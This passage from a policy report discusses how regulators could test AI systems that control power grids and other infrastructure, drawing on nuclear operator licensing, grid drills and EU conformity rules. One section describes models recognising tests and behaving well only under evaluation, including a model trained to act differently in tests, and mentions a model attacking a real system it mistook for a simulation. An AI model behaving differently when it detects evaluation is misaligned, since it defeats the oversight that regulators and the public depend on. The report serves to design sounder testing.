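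Trials also have to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. Repeating a few scenarios many times causes the same problem. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each and the result depends entirely on the scenario, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%, not 0.1%. The correct bound will usually lie between these figures, so testers should report the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

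An update to the model or the software around it changes the system that the testers examined. *Physical AI* notes that even a different control rate alters the system under test, so a voltage system that starts acting every two seconds instead of every ten needs new trials. If a developer updated its model every month, one simulator could not finish 30,000 trials before the next version arrived, but a hundred copies could finish in about 25 hours. An electricity company could also insist on keeping a tested version until the next one had passed.

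### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of trials. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding work, and was asked which kind each one was. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use ranged from 76% to 89% across the models, where guessing would give 50%. Among the closed models, the newest in each developer's family scored highest, so the models of late 2026 are probably even better at recognising tests.

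These results don't show that a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody has asked, or that suspecting a test changes its behaviour. Evidence on the second point is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added or removed a model's written thoughts about being tested. In a 2025 experiment, this changed how often the model acted covertly, but in a 2026 one it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished tests from real use somewhere in its internal workings.

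*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Declining was honest, but a regulator with a legal deadline could not easily do the same.

Test recognition can greatly weaken the statistics. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Only 3,000 of 30,000 trials then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the bound is 0.1% rather than the apparent 0.01%. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no such evidence. The opposite error is also dangerous, because a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation may attack it, as happened in Anthropic's incidents.

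Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily a model can recognise a test alongside the test's safety results. Infrastructure companies can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real sensor data and operators' messages. Normal work, where there is no test for the model to detect, also provides evidence, because the log records whether the voltage system complies each time an operator overrides it.

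Testers with access to a model's internals may also be able to make it behave during a test as it would with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then removed the difference by adjusting its internal activity. This is promising, but developers of closed models rarely give outsiders access to the internals.

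### Reactor, grid and EU rules as models

Nuclear examiners face the same problem with human candidates, who can rehearse a scenario they recognise. The NRC therefore requires every scenario to be new or significantly modified. A modified scenario must include at least two events that did not appear in the plant's previous two examinations. NRC guidance on examination security also bars people who have seen the examination from coaching candidates. A regulator testing AI could copy both rules by writing new instructions for each test and keeping them from anyone who trains the model.

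A candidate for a reactor operator's licence must respond to at least four equipment failures and two major emergencies, and take manual control of at least one automatic function. Only actions that the examiner can verify count towards these totals, which excludes phoning a colleague to open a valve.

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require licensed nuclear operators to pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training programme, which lasts at most two years. The standard programme includes practice with a faulty automatic control system. Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they can return. A grid regulator could adapt this rule by requiring operators to work a minimum number of hours with the AI switched off,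 which would also keep their manual skills fresh. The planned revision of federal nuclear rules includes the rules for operators' licences, according to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026).

Rules for the electricity grid test organisations more than individual operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, requires people in the main control-room roles to be certified. They qualify by passing a written examination, which cannot show how they would act in an emergency. Drills partly fill this gap. Under *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*, the organisations that coordinate the grid across a region must hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year. NERC's older *Standard EOP-005-2* (2009) required transmission companies to verify at least every five years that their restoration plans would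 work. That interval is far too long for AI, because a developer may replace a model several times in five years.

The EU uses conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For AI in critical infrastructure, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets the developer do this check itself, without an outside body. The Act requires the developer to test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, but it doesn't set the thresholds. A developer could decide to accept a failure rate of up to 1% for its stop button, run 300 trials and declare that the button passed. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the developer planned for the change in the original one.

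| Model | What it tests | How often | Who runs it | What AI testing would need to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator licensing | Individuals and crews, on a simulator | Before licensing, then every year | NRC at first, then usually the company | Tests of the AI itself, and unannounced exercises |
| Grid certification and drills | Individuals' knowledge; regional restoration | Two drills a year | NERC for certificates; grid organisations for drills | Drills for the sudden loss of an AI system |
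| EU conformity assessment | The product | Before sale and after substantial changes | The developer | Outside testers, fixed thresholds and tests of operators |

### Who could run the tests

No single institution could run all five stages. Government AI institutes are best placed to handle the written instructions, since they already study how models behave. Two *EvalDetectBench* researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. But Khan points out that the government does not yet have the model access, testing methods or specialist staff it would need.

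National laboratories would suit the simulations and some of the shutdown drills. Idaho National Laboratory has its own power grid, which it can isolate for experiments, so a failed shutdown there would not cut power to homes. The ATOMIC Act would fund laboratories to evaluate AI for nuclear risks, and its sponsors promise to protect developers' trade secrets. A programme for power grids would need the same protection and would also need to cover small industrial controllers.

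Regulators could also use private auditors. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a June 2026 proposal for CAISI to license "independent verification organizations" to audit the largest developers. A developer that broke the rules, for example by failing to report a hazard an auditor had found, could pay $1 million per violation. The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) also defines such organisations, but its definition of a frontier model requires more than 10^26 computing operations, which would exclude most equipment controllers.

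Khan notes that certified assessors do not exist yet, and suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. That makes sense for the models, but it would not work for thousands of water plants and substations, where the people and equipment differ from site to site.

At those sites, a regulator could let electricity companies run their own drills and send inspectors to a random sample of them. The NRC oversees the testing of reactor operators in a similar way. It once required every operator to pass an NRC-run examination during each six-year licence. Taylor (1993), in *Final Amendments to 10 CFR Part 55 on Renewal of Licenses*, asked the commissioners to approve dropping that requirement, and it is no longer in the rules. Companies now normally test their own operators under an NRC-approved programme, but the NRC can ask to see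 the tests and can run them itself. Under Part 53, the newer framework for other reactor designs, NRC staff also have the right to attend (eCFR).

There is no standard price for such a programme, but the computing would probably cost less than the people. A system that acts every four seconds makes 75 decisions in a five-minute trial, so at one cent per decision, 30,000 trials would cost $22,500. Building an accurate simulator, labelling instructions and taking operators off their shifts would cost much more. Apart from some excluded activities, the NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A large AI developer could easily pay a similar fee, but a small town's water utility would struggle to, so small utilities might need to share a simulator and a testing team.

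Testers also need different access at each stage. They can give the model written instructions through an ordinary connection, but they need its weights to adjust its internal activity. For drills, they need the infrastructure operator's equipment, logs and staff, which the developer cannot provide. If a law gave testers access only to the developer, they could not test the return to manual control.

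Test results also need to have consequences. Under OpenAI's proposed federal framework, as Khan describes it, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Infrastructure regulators could be stricter without delaying a model's public release. They could bar a system from controlling equipment until it had passed, but let it give advice in the meantime.
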